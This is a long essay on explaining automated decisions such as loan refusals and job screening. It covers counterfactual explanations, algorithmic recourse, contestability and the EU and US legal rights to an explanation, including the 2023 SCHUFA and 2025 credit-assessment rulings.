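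The school could fit a new line near each applicant, as LIME does. Babic and Cohen think this makes matters worse, because two applicants may then get explanations that can't both describe the school's rule. They compare the method to a court clerk who has to tell a prisoner why the judge denied parole. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions and sees that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. The prisoner hadn't, so the clerk gives that as the reason, although the judge may never have thought about diplomas. Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design". The clerk's reason might lead the prisoner to study for a year to no purpose, and lawyers to attack the judge for a policy that doesn't exist.

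Giving people different explanations isn't always insincere. In the scoring system that Winnie Taylor described, points for length of residence fall and later rise again, so a lender could truthfully give two applicants opposite advice about moving. A counterfactual is also less open to the charge of insincerity if someone has checked it on the model itself.

Still, Babic and Cohen's argument creates a problem for Vredenburgh. To show that explanations are not too burdensome to provide, she relies partly on techniques that approximate a complex model with simple rules. If Babic and Cohen are right, the resulting explanations may be easy to provide only because they leave out what actually decided the case.

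Babic and Cohen want organisations to start with a model that people can read, not to leave applicants with nothing. They would accept an opaque model only if there is evidence that it suits the task better. They wouldn't require this everywhere, but for donor organs and criminal justice they would give up some accuracy to get the real reasons. They would presumably rather the lender gave no reason than an invented one, and would ask the lender to show that it needed a complex model.

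### What the audit leaves out

The silent lender does best on Taylor's approach, since the auditor found its results accurate and even-handed. But such an audit can miss wrongs to individuals. Suppose the lender refused 50 of the 10,000 applicants, 25 men and 25 women, because of mistakes in its records. A comparison of the two groups will show nothing unfair. The auditor might estimate the number of mistaken refusals by checking a sample of files, but most of the 50 would never learn that they were refused by mistake.

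The lender could solve much of this problem without explaining anything, by showing all applicants their records and inviting corrections. If every record were then accurate, Taylor would have little left to object to, but Vredenburgh would still object that applicants can't make plans or judge the lender's rules for themselves. They have only the auditor's word that the rules are good, and the auditor may have tested for the wrong things. The disagreement is partly about how far to trust auditors and partly about whether it is enough for somebody else to check that an institution treats people well.

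The philosophers David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* that decision-makers owe a duty of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using an opaque system can violate it. This duty covers how decision-makers form their beliefs as well as how they act. A loan officer who refuses someone because of a score, with no idea what the score is based on, may not have properly considered that person's case, even if the refusal is correct and the applicant never asks about it. On this view, the applicant is owed a decision made in the right way, and a letter sent afterwards can't provide that.

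### Means and ends

Some of these disagreements may arise because people have different purposes in mind. In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge distinguishes the proximate aim of explaining a model from the ultimate aim. He adapts the terms from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who used them for causes. The proximate cause of a warbler's migration on a particular day may be that the weather has turned cold, while the ultimate causes include the lack of food in winter. The proximate aim of an explanation is for someone to understand some aspect of a model, as in Buchholz's scheme, and the ultimate aim is whatever that understanding is for. Boge argues that the ultimate aim varies with the setting and may have nothing to do with explanation.

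In medicine, the ultimate aim of an explanation might be for patients to consent to the most reliable treatment. Boge describes a conference where attendees were asked to imagine they needed cancer surgery. They could choose a human surgeon and a 15% chance of dying, or a robot and a 2% chance, but nobody knew how the robot worked and they couldn't ask questions about it. All but one chose the human. An explanation might save lives if it led patients who would make the same choice to accept the robot instead.

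In hiring, the ultimate aim of an explanation might be to establish who is responsible. Boge discusses an imaginary system that ranks a job applicant called April last, partly because she is a Black woman. If a personnel officer has an explanation that reveals this and rejects her anyway, the officer is responsible for the decision. The explanation goes to the officer, although April is the one with a complaint.

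This distinction resolves part of the dispute. Taylor and Vredenburgh could agree, for example, that lenders should treat groups equally. Researchers could then find out whether audits or explanations serve that aim better.

But Vredenburgh's ultimate aim includes the applicant's own ability to plan and object. An auditor can't exercise that ability for the applicant, just as a hospital can't consent for a patient who is able to decide. And people who value explanation as a form of respect don't regard it as a means to anything else.

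The setting doesn't always determine the ultimate aim of an explanation either. If a hospital wants patients to accept the robot surgeon, any reassuring story might be enough, but if it wants them to make an informed choice, it has to give them an accurate account, even if some then choose the human surgeon. A lender and a refused applicant can likewise disagree about the purpose of a refusal letter. Someone who sides with the applicant, as Vredenburgh does, still has to show that the explanations lenders can give would help people to plan and object.

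## Can an explanation help a person change or contest a decision?

Researchers use the term "recourse" for a person's ability to get a better decision by changing their own circumstances. To plan for this, an applicant needs to know which changes would lead to a better decision next time. Contestation means challenging a decision to have it overturned, and for that an applicant needs evidence that the decision was wrong.

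Counterfactual explanations are supposed to help people change or contest a decision, and Wachter and colleagues also intended them to help people understand it. For the applicant who earns £30,000, the single sentence "We would have approved your loan at an income of £35,000" would have to serve all three purposes.

### The nearest approval

To produce that sentence, a computer searches for made-up inputs that are as close as possible to the real ones but lead to the desired output. In the method of Wachter and colleagues, it looks for the inputs x′ that solve

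min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the applicant's recorded inputs, here an income of £30,000 and a neighbourhood wealth of −2.
- x′ is the made-up set of inputs.
- f(x′) is the model's output for x′, and y′ is the desired output, here a score of −0.5.
- λ is the penalty for missing the desired output. In practice, the computer raises λ in steps until the output is close enough.
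- d(x, x′) is the distance between the real inputs and the made-up ones.

Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

To find the MAD for income, the lender measures how far each person's income is from the median, then takes the median of those gaps. If incomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of £10,000, the MAD is about £6,745. Dividing by the MAD puts income and neighbourhood wealth on a common scale, and a few very rich applicants hardly affect the MAD.

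For the loan, the best made-up income depends on λ:

| λ | Income that minimises the total |
|---|---|
| 1 | £30,000 |
| 10 | £34,259 |
| 100 | £34,926 |
| 1,000 | £34,993 |

When λ is 1, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the search stays where it started. As λ grows, the answer approaches £35,000. The neighbourhood stays at −2 throughout, because changing it would add distance without affecting the score.

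The choice of distance matters more in complicated models. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, undergraduate grade average and entrance exam score. They looked for changes to these inputs that would have given each student an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, some results included impossible grade averages, such as −1.6 and 8.4. With the MAD version, only exam scores and race changed.

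For the two Black students in the example, the counterfactual included being white, which shows that the network used race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts the output depends on.

### From a number to an action

The applicant now knows what income would have been enough, but not how to reach it. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identify several assumptions people make when they treat such a figure as advice, including that each change to an input corresponds to something a person can do. People can raise their income by changing jobs, getting a raise or working longer hours, and each of these may also change other inputs.

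Suppose another lender gives one point for every £1,000 of income and two points for every year in the current job, and requires 41 points. An applicant earns £30,000 and has been in their current job for three years. The lender truthfully explains that an income of £35,000 would have been enough.

| What the applicant does | Income | Years in job | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £30,000 | 3 | 36 |
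| Takes a new job at £35,000 | £35,000 | 0 | 35 |
| Stays for a year and gets a £3,000 raise | £33,000 | 4 | 41 |

The applicant who changes jobs to earn £35,000 ends up with fewer points than before, while one who stays in the same job gets the loan on £33,000. The explanation was true only if everything else stayed the same, which is often impossible in practice. It also left out time in the job, so it gave the applicant no reason to avoid changing jobs.

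Advice therefore needs causal knowledge. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) proposes starting from the actions a person could take, working out everything each action would change, and recommending the least demanding one that leads to approval. It shows that finding the nearest counterfactual first and correcting it afterwards isn't enough, because the resulting actions may still be impossible or harder than necessary.

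A lender rarely knows enough to do this with certainty. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true structural equations, the exact rules by which each fact about a person responds to its causes. As one alternative, they propose estimating an action's average effect on similar people and looking for actions that will probably succeed. But an average can be misleading for an individual. If half of the people who stay for a year get a raise of £6,000 and the other half get nothing, the average raise is £3,000. Those who get the raise will then have 44 points, and the others only 38.

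Another assumption is that a lender can use its data to compare how hard different changes would be. Suppose an applicant could qualify with either £8,000 more income or one more year in the same job. In one lender's data, £5,000 of income is equivalent to a year of employment, so £8,000 counts as 1.6 years and the lender recommends waiting. In a competitor's data, £10,000 is equivalent to a year, so £8,000 counts as 0.8 years and the competitor recommends earning more. Neither scale measures how hard the changes would be for this applicant. Someone who looks after a parent, for example, may be unable to take on extra shifts that would be easy for someone who lives alone.

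Even a change that is easy for the applicant may be unwise. Barocas and colleagues imagine someone who is about to move to a job with better health insurance. A lender might advise them to stay in their current job to build up years of employment. Following that advice would improve their chance of getting the loan, but they would give up the better insurance.

People also need time to follow advice, and the model may change before they finish. If the lender's supplier raises the average income in the formula from £40,000 to £41,000, an applicant who has raised their income to £35,000 will score −0.6 and be refused again. Wachter and colleagues suggest keeping the old model for that person, or promising in a contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms by a certain date. Either would make the advice dependable, but the lender would bear the risk that its old model was wrong.

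Barocas and colleagues add that a model may not reward steady progress. It might score people with two to four years in a job higher than people with five, so someone who overshoots the target is no better off. Loans also come with different interest rates, so a lender could tell an applicant how to qualify for an expensive loan without explaining how to get a cheap one.

A lender could give better advice if it knew more about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on people's lives to respect their choices. They note that people willingly tell lawyers private things, but lawyers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests. They suggest considering a similar duty for organisations that explain their decisions, and studying what people actually do after receiving an explanation. Such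 studies would be valuable because most of these objections concern what happens after the applicant reads the letter.

### Advice that changes the score but not the borrower

An applicant might follow the advice, get the loan and still not repay it. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021) point out in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* that an action can improve a prediction without improving the outcome it predicts.

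The lender that adds 0.5 to the scores of people who apply on Tuesdays could tell someone who earns £30,000 and applied on a Monday, "We would have approved your loan if you had applied on a Tuesday." The explanation is true, and the applicant could easily act on it and get the loan. But applying a day later doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. A more realistic example, from *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022), is a job applicant who adds keywords to a CV. The keywords may be common among qualified people, but adding them doesn't make the applicant better at the job.

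Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a model. Freiesleben describes them as counterfactuals that change the prediction but not the underlying fact.

This kind of advice also stops working if enough people take it. Suppose 1,000 people apply on Tuesdays and 95% of them would repay, compared with 85% of everyone else. If 1,000 of the others switch to Tuesday, the Tuesday figure falls to (950 + 850) / 2,000 = 90%. When the lender notices the extra defaults, it refits its model and reduces the bonus for applying on Tuesday, so the advice no longer helps people who were about to follow it. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes a general pattern in which models become less accurate, organisations keep redesigning them, and the advice keeps changing. It proposes designing the model and the advice together, and reports that causal advice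 greatly reduces the incentive to game the model.

König and colleagues would recommend only actions that improve both the prediction and the real outcome. In a looser version of their proposal, people would change only things that cause the outcome. Vredenburgh's example of paying off debts would qualify, but waiting for Tuesday would not.

This restriction is good for the lender and for later applicants. It is less clearly good for the person who asked, because it may keep them from learning the easiest way to get a loan. It also requires the lender to know what causes repayment, and a model that predicts repayment well doesn't provide that knowledge. Nor does the restriction help an applicant who would have repaid the loan anyway and was refused by mistake.

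### What it means for a refusal to be wrong

Recourse treats the refusal as correct and asks the applicant to change. Contestation treats it as possibly incorrect and asks the lender to change. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define what "incorrect" could mean by distinguishing three decisions about the same person:

- The *normatively correct* decision is to approve people who would in fact repay and refuse everyone else.
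- The *epistemically correct* decision is to approve people if p(x) > τ. Here x stands for the true facts of the kinds the model uses, p(x) is the real probability that someone with those facts will repay, and τ is the lowest probability the lender will tolerate.
- The *actual* decision relies on the model's estimate of that probability and on the facts in the lender's file. Either may be wrong.

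A refusal is normatively contestable if approval was the normatively correct decision, and epistemically contestable if approval was the epistemically correct one. "Normative" here refers to the lender's own aim of lending to people who will repay. Someone could object to that aim, or to the level of τ, but Freiesleben and colleagues leave those disputes aside.

These definitions can give different answers for the same person. The lender breaks even on people with a 90% chance of repaying, and only 85% of people who earn £30,000 would repay, so refusing them is epistemically correct. But the refusal is normatively contestable for the 85% who would have repaid. They have a complaint by the lender's own standard but no obvious way to prove it, because nobody can tell at the time which applicants would repay.

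Freiesleben and colleagues add a much weaker condition. A decision is *somewhere contestable* if the model would make an epistemically incorrect decision for some set of inputs within a small distance of the person's own. The mistake may concern a hypothetical applicant who resembles the real one.

### Why a local explanation finds only nearby errors

A model trained on a German credit dataset refused someone a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Approving someone because they asked for 38 more seems absurd, and most people would take this as proof that the refusal was a mistake.

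The proof is incomplete. Two almost identical people should normally get the same decision, so the model has probably made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may have been approving the larger loan rather than refusing the smaller one.

For example, suppose a lending model's only input is the person's true probability of repaying, and the lender should approve anyone above 0.5. The model is badly fitted and approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses someone at 0.2, and the counterfactual is that it would have approved them at 0.26. Someone at 0.26 should also be refused, so the counterfactual exposes an error in the model, but the refusal at 0.2 was correct.

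LIME proves even less. In the German example, it showed that asking for more money slightly raised the chance of approval, the opposite of what people expect. If that expectation is right and LIME describes the model accurately enough, some of the model's estimates for similar applications must be wrong. But the decisions on those applications may all still be correct. For example, if the approval threshold is 50%, a model that estimates someone's chance of repaying at 80% when it is really 60% still makes the right decision.

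All this depends on people's expectations being sound, and sometimes they aren't. A lender may have good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

The German model is easy to criticise because it was right about 68% of the people in the test data, whereas approving everyone would have been right about 70%. A better model would probably produce fewer absurd counterfactuals, but any explanation that compares the applicant with a neighbouring case would still leave open which of the two cases the model got wrong.

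### Evidence about the applicant's own case

Freiesleben and colleagues think three other kinds of evidence can justify overturning a decision.

One is disagreement among equally good models, known as predictive multiplicity. Developers make some choices arbitrarily, such as the random numbers that start the training process, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 40 would approve an applicant while 60 would refuse. Whichever decision is correct, at least 40 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random from the group had at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this person.

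That is a good reason to look at the case again, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision. The guaranteed chance of error is the smaller of the two shares, so it cannot exceed 50%. It also doesn't depend on which side the lender's model was on. If 90 models would approve and the lender used one of the ten that would refuse, the guaranteed figure is only 10%, although the applicant seems to have a stronger case than before. If every model learned the same mistake from the same records, as could have happened with the pneumonia patients who had asthma, the models will all agree and the figure will be zero.

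Incorrect facts are more straightforward evidence. If the applicant can prove that the file is wrong, and the model would have approved the loan with the right facts, the lender has to reverse the refusal or admit that it doesn't trust its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to see the information the lender used and to have "what-if" access, which lets them enter other values and see the model's output.

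The remaining kind is overruling evidence, a fact the model did not use that would change the decision. For example, if software flags a student for cheating, the student might produce early drafts and handwritten notes. Such evidence is often the closest anyone can get to showing that a decision was normatively wrong. But relying on it shifts work onto the person, who has to find the evidence and explain why it matters.

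Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that having more information does not, on average, increase the number of normatively incorrect decisions. Their proof works if the threshold is 50%, but it can fail at the lender's 90%. Suppose the lender approves 100 people with a 92% chance of repaying, so it is wrong about eight. New information then splits them into 50 with a 96% chance and 50 with an 88% chance. The lender approves the first 50, of whom two default, and refuses the rest, of whom 44 would have repaid. The number of wrong decisions rises from eight to 46. If each repaid loan earns £1,000 and each default costs £9,000, the lender's profit also rises, from £20,000 to £30,000.

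There is still a case for hearing refused applicants despite this problem, because they submit evidence to turn a refusal into an approval. If an applicant's rent payment records raise their chance of repaying from 85% to 95%, the refusal had an 85% chance of being wrong, while an approval has a 5% chance of being wrong.

### Letting applicants ask the questions

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard. They count a decision as contestable if the person can get enough evidence to trigger a review, even if it isn't enough to overturn the decision. An applicant who learns that she would have been approved for a slightly larger loan meets that standard, though this oddity doesn't prove the refusal wrong. So the two papers disagree less about counterfactuals than their definitions suggest.

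Huang and Grote then consider how well counterfactuals reveal three sorts of failure. Counterfactuals are best at revealing discrimination. If an employer's model rejected an applicant but would have given him an interview had he been white, he has strong grounds for a complaint. He isn't arguing that the model mispredicted his performance, so it doesn't matter that nearby errors prove little about accuracy.

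The right counterfactual is hard to get because the employer, like the lender, can choose among many true ones. Huang and Grote call this multiplicity the Rashomon problem. The counterfactuals that help people plan involve things they can change, while those that reveal discrimination usually involve things they can't, such as race or age, so one explanation is unlikely to serve both purposes. Discrimination may also show up only when several characteristics are changed together. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With three such characteristics, each with two possible values, there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

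A model can also fail to fit an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that his risk would have been lower if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. The explanation helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see this.

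In their remaining case, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual about that figure would reveal the mistake, but she may get one about something else. Huang and Grote think it would be easier for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

Their main proposal is to let people choose their own counterfactuals and test a limited number of them on the model. Mittelstadt and colleagues had already called for interactive explanations that make decisions easier to contest. If applicants choose the questions, they can use what they know about themselves, and the lender can't pick the most flattering answer. One query with the same income and a different address could be enough to expose the lender that secretly marks down poor areas.

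The limit is there because answers reveal how the model works. Suppose an applicant knows that the income cut-off is between £30,000 and £50,000, and can ask only whether the lender would approve a given income. The applicant can find the cut-off to within £100 in eight queries by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. A model with hundreds of inputs would take far more queries, but people could share their results. Queries can also expose information about the people whose records were used to train the model.

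People who get only a few queries have to know what to ask. Kyle Behm knew that he had bipolar disorder but may not have connected it with a personality test. Huang and Grote therefore want case workers to help, as Vredenburgh does, and they suggest publishing a summary of the inputs that usually matter most. They accept that this would be expensive and that well-off people might be better at using what they learn to manipulate their scores. Their proposal also lacks the main attraction of counterfactuals, which is that a computer can produce them cheaply without anyone's help.

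### Two refusals

How much any of this helps depends on what went wrong. Suppose the lender with the original formula sends two people the same letter: "We would have approved your loan at an income of £35,000." One earns £36,000, but the lender's file shows £30,000. The other does earn £30,000 but would have repaid the loan.

| Information | Earns £36,000, file shows £30,000 | Earns £30,000, would have repaid |
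|---|---|---|
| The counterfactual in the letter | The file must be wrong | Income decided the case |
| "Income contributed −1 to your score" | Income counted against the applicant, but the mistake is easy to miss | Income counted against the applicant |
| A copy of the file | The wrong figure | Nothing wrong |
| A query with an income of £36,000 | The correct score is −0.4, which is enough | Nothing about this applicant |
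| The decisions of equally good models | Probably nothing, since they would all use the wrong figure | Possibly that the estimate for people on £30,000 is uncertain |
| Ten years of rent paid on time | Not needed | Possibly a reason to approve |

The first applicant can discover the mistake from the letter alone, and a payslip should be enough to correct it. This refusal is epistemically contestable if the model is right about people who earn £36,000. When income is a model's only input, the counterfactual will expose any error in the file that caused the refusal, because the applicant's true income must be above the figure in the letter.

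When a decision depends on more inputs, a counterfactual may not reveal an error in the data. Suppose the lender that awards points for income and years of employment has the right income on file, £30,000, but has recorded six years in the job as three. The applicant should have 42 points and gets 36. The lender could truthfully write that an income of £35,000 would have been enough, but this would give the applicant no hint of the mistake. If the lender added a second counterfactual, that five and a half years in the job would also have been enough, the applicant would see the mistake at once.

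This is why Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. Their best argument for the method is that it helps people find errors of this kind. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of facts about someone, and a person who receives all of them won't know where to start. Counterfactuals show which ones to check. They assume that everything else stays the same, which makes them poor advice, because when people change jobs, their income and length of employment change together. But the assumption is reasonable for finding mistakes in a file, because a typing error usually changes only one number. The EU's highest court has also looked favourably on this kind of information.

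The letter helps even the second applicant. Knowing that income decided the case, they can look for evidence that their income is a poor guide to whether they will repay, such as ten years of paying a rent higher than the loan instalments. Yaojun used his counterfactual similarly, to find out which fact about himself the model had left out. But an applicant with no such evidence can't show that the refusal was a mistake, however much the lender discloses about its model.

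## What does the law require to be explained?

How much a lender has to disclose depends on where it operates and how it made the decision. In the European Union, three laws can apply to one refused loan. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all kinds of personal data. The Consumer Credit Directive covers most consumer loans other than mortgages. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, and the European Commission's guide, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring and CV sorting among the high-risk uses. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and Britain and California have newer rules.

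| Law | What triggers the duty | What has to be explained | By whom, to whom | For what purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects and no meaningful human involvement | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data | Whoever controls the data, to the person it concerns | Understanding and challenging the decision |
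| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit check that involves automated processing of personal data | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | Lender to consumer | Responding and asking for a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision with significant effects, based on a listed high-risk system, that the person thinks harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The organisation using the system, to the person affected | Exercising other rights |
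| US Regulation B | A refusal of credit, however the lender reached it | The specific principal reasons | Lender to applicant | Preventing discrimination and teaching people about credit |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Whoever controls the data, to the person it concerns | Responding, reaching a human and contesting the decision |
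| California's automated decision rules | A significant decision in which technology replaces human judgment | The logic, and how the business used the output | Business to consumer, on request | Understanding how a business used one's data |

The American rule fits Robbins's view that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. A bank clerk in Chicago who refuses a loan on a hunch owes the applicant reasons, but none of the three European provisions would apply to a clerk in Vienna who did the same without a computer.

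### The argument over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Other articles of the GDPR entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

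In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that none of this amounted to a right to have a particular decision explained. They separated explanations of how a system works from explanations of one decision, and explanations given before a decision from those given afterwards. For the applicant who earns £30,000, the possibilities are:

| | Before the decision | After the decision |
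|---|---|---|
| How the system works | "We refuse anyone who earns less than £35,000" | The same statement |
| This decision | Impossible, since nobody has made it yet | "Your recorded income was £30,000, which gave you a score of −1" |

Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide the information around the time they obtain someone's data, which is usually before any decision, when they can only describe the system. Article 15 lets people ask for information later, but it uses the same wording, including a reference to "envisaged" consequences, so Wachter and colleagues interpreted it the same way. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's introduction, mentions an explanation of the decision reached, but recitals only guide interpretation, and the binding list of safeguards in Article 22 does not include explanation.

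Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for example to contest a decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation were separate. Anyone who knows the one-line loan formula and the income on file can calculate the score of −1, so an account of the system already explains the decision. But few people could do the same with a neural network, even if the lender gave them all of it, so the distinction matters most for the models that are hardest to explain.

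### Who has to answer for a bought score?

The argument assumed that somebody had made an automated decision. When a bank buys its scores from a supplier, it can say that its staff made the decision, and the supplier can say that it only provided a number. The applicant might then get no explanation from either.

The EU's highest court largely closed this gap on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord who receives the score "draws strongly" on it. When a lender buys its scores, the ruling puts a duty on the supplier, which knows how the formula works and when it changed.

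The ruling helps applicants less when staff really weigh the score against other evidence. European data protection authorities had already said that human involvement has to be more than "a token review". A loan officer who approves every recommendation doesn't take the decision outside Article 22, but one who regularly departs from the score might. Applicants can't easily tell which kind of officer handled their file.

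### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled most of the 2017 dispute in a case about a mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had automatically assessed her credit standing as too low. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian court had already found that the agency broke the GDPR. The agency had given her neither meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment nor an adequate reason why it couldn't. The court that had to enforce this finding asked the Court of Justice what the agency should do.

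The judgment of 27 February 2025 requires the agency to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer organisations, notes that the judgment recognises a "genuine right to an explanation" and refers to the result of the "actual" profiling. In the terms of the 2017 dispute, that means an explanation of a specific decision, given after the decision was made.

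The law requires an explanation to be concise and intelligible, so handing over the algorithm isn't enough. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report notes that a detailed description of every step would fail for the same reason. It also mentions research by Britain's financial regulator in which people who got more information about an algorithm's inner workings showed worse judgement on average. That fits the apartment-price experiments, in which people who could see a model's workings were worse at spotting its large mistakes.

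The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. That is in effect a counterfactual explanation, but one counterfactual may not be enough. The lender that secretly gives weight to neighbourhood wealth could send an applicant a letter with a true counterfactual that mentions only income. That letter should fail the Court's test, because people have to be able to understand *which* data the organisation used.

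The Court derived this standard from the purpose of the right. People need the information mainly to use their rights under Article 22 to give their view and contest the decision. BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argued similarly in 2019 that someone with a right to correct errors has to be able to see them, and someone with a right against discrimination has to see which factors counted. Buchholz similarly recommends working backwards from a goal to the explanation that serves it, though here the law sets the goal.

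### Trade secrets and black boxes

The Court rejected a general exemption in Austrian law for cases in which disclosure would compromise a trade secret. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or someone else's personal data, must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

Suppose the credit agency considers its formula secret but is willing to reveal that it used income. An authority could examine the formula, confirm that the address plays no part, and let the agency tell the applicant only about income and the cut-off. The applicant would get a usable explanation that the authority had checked. This would remove much of the agency's opportunity to mislead, at least in disputes that reach the authority.

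Data Protection Report doubts that this will be simple. It isn't clear which authority would be responsible for a global business, whether the authority's staff would understand the secret, or how a company would appeal against disclosure. The applicant also has to pursue the case. In the phone dispute, that meant years of litigation over €10 a month, which few people would attempt.

The judgment leaves unclear what happens when even a model's developers can't say how it reached its result. Data Protection Report warns that a local or counterfactual explanation could be expensive and still only approximate. Even so, ignorance seems a weak defence. Górski notes that the same court recognised in a 2022 case that AI can produce decisions whose reasons nobody can trace, depriving people of an effective legal remedy. An agency that doesn't know what its model did will also struggle to describe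 the principles it "actually applied".

### A separate rule for consumer credit

Since 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive has given consumers a more specific right. If a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. According to Górski, the explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also give their own view and ask for a review.

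The GDPR right applies only to decisions that are *solely* automated, so a lender can avoid it by having its staff play a real part. The directive's word "involves" also covers the common situation in which a person decides with a model's help. A loan officer who weighs the score against a conversation with the applicant, for example, still has to explain the score and what difference it made.

The directive puts the duty to explain on the lender, even if a supplier holds the evidence, so lenders now have a legal reason to insist on documentation before they sign a contract with the supplier. Courts have had almost no time to decide how much detail they will require.

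### Did the 2026 amendments postpone Article 86?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right was due to start on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU delayed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which raised the question of whether this right had been delayed too.

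The official texts indicate that Article 86 was not postponed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring and recruitment tools. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the Commission's copy of the amended text, shows. The new regulation amends Articles 77 and 95 but no article between them. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reprints the current list of exceptions to the August 2026 start date, none of which covers Article 86. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* likewise concludes that obligations the amendments don't address keep their old dates.

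Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but it may cover few decisions so far. It covers decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. An applicant refused credit could argue that the list already exists and that credit scoring is on it. A lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The lender's argument has some force, because those rules also exempt listed systems that pose no significant risk, and nobody can apply the exemption before it takes effect. Recital 40 of the amending regulation, which gives the reasons for the delay, doesn't mention Article 86.

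Another provision, the amended Article 111, could matter for longer. It applies the Act to most high-risk systems already in use before the new start date only if their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would exempt a 2025 scoring model from Article 86 indefinitely, as long as the lender never significantly changed its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The European Parliament and Council discuss the exemption in terms of what manufacturers must do and certify, so a court might decide that it doesn't remove an individual's right to an explanation, but lenders have a good argument from the wording that it does.

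### What Article 86 adds

Even when Article 86 applies in full, it will apply only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive takes precedence over it in credit scoring. BEUC notes that the GDPR also takes precedence where its equivalent right applies. For this reason, Article 86 will probably have limited practical effect, according to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society.

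Article 86 could still matter when a person plays a real part in the decision, because the GDPR right may not apply. It could cover a recruiter who uses software to rank applicants. It could also cover a mortgage adviser who makes the final decision with the help of a score, since mortgages are outside the Consumer Credit Directive.

The required explanation is also different. Suppose software ranks 200 job applicants, and the recruiter reads the top 20 applications and rejects the rest. To explain the system's role, the employer has to tell the person ranked 40th that nobody read their application. That may be more useful than a list of ranking factors, because it suggests that the rejection was really automated. The applicant could then demand the fuller explanation that the GDPR requires.

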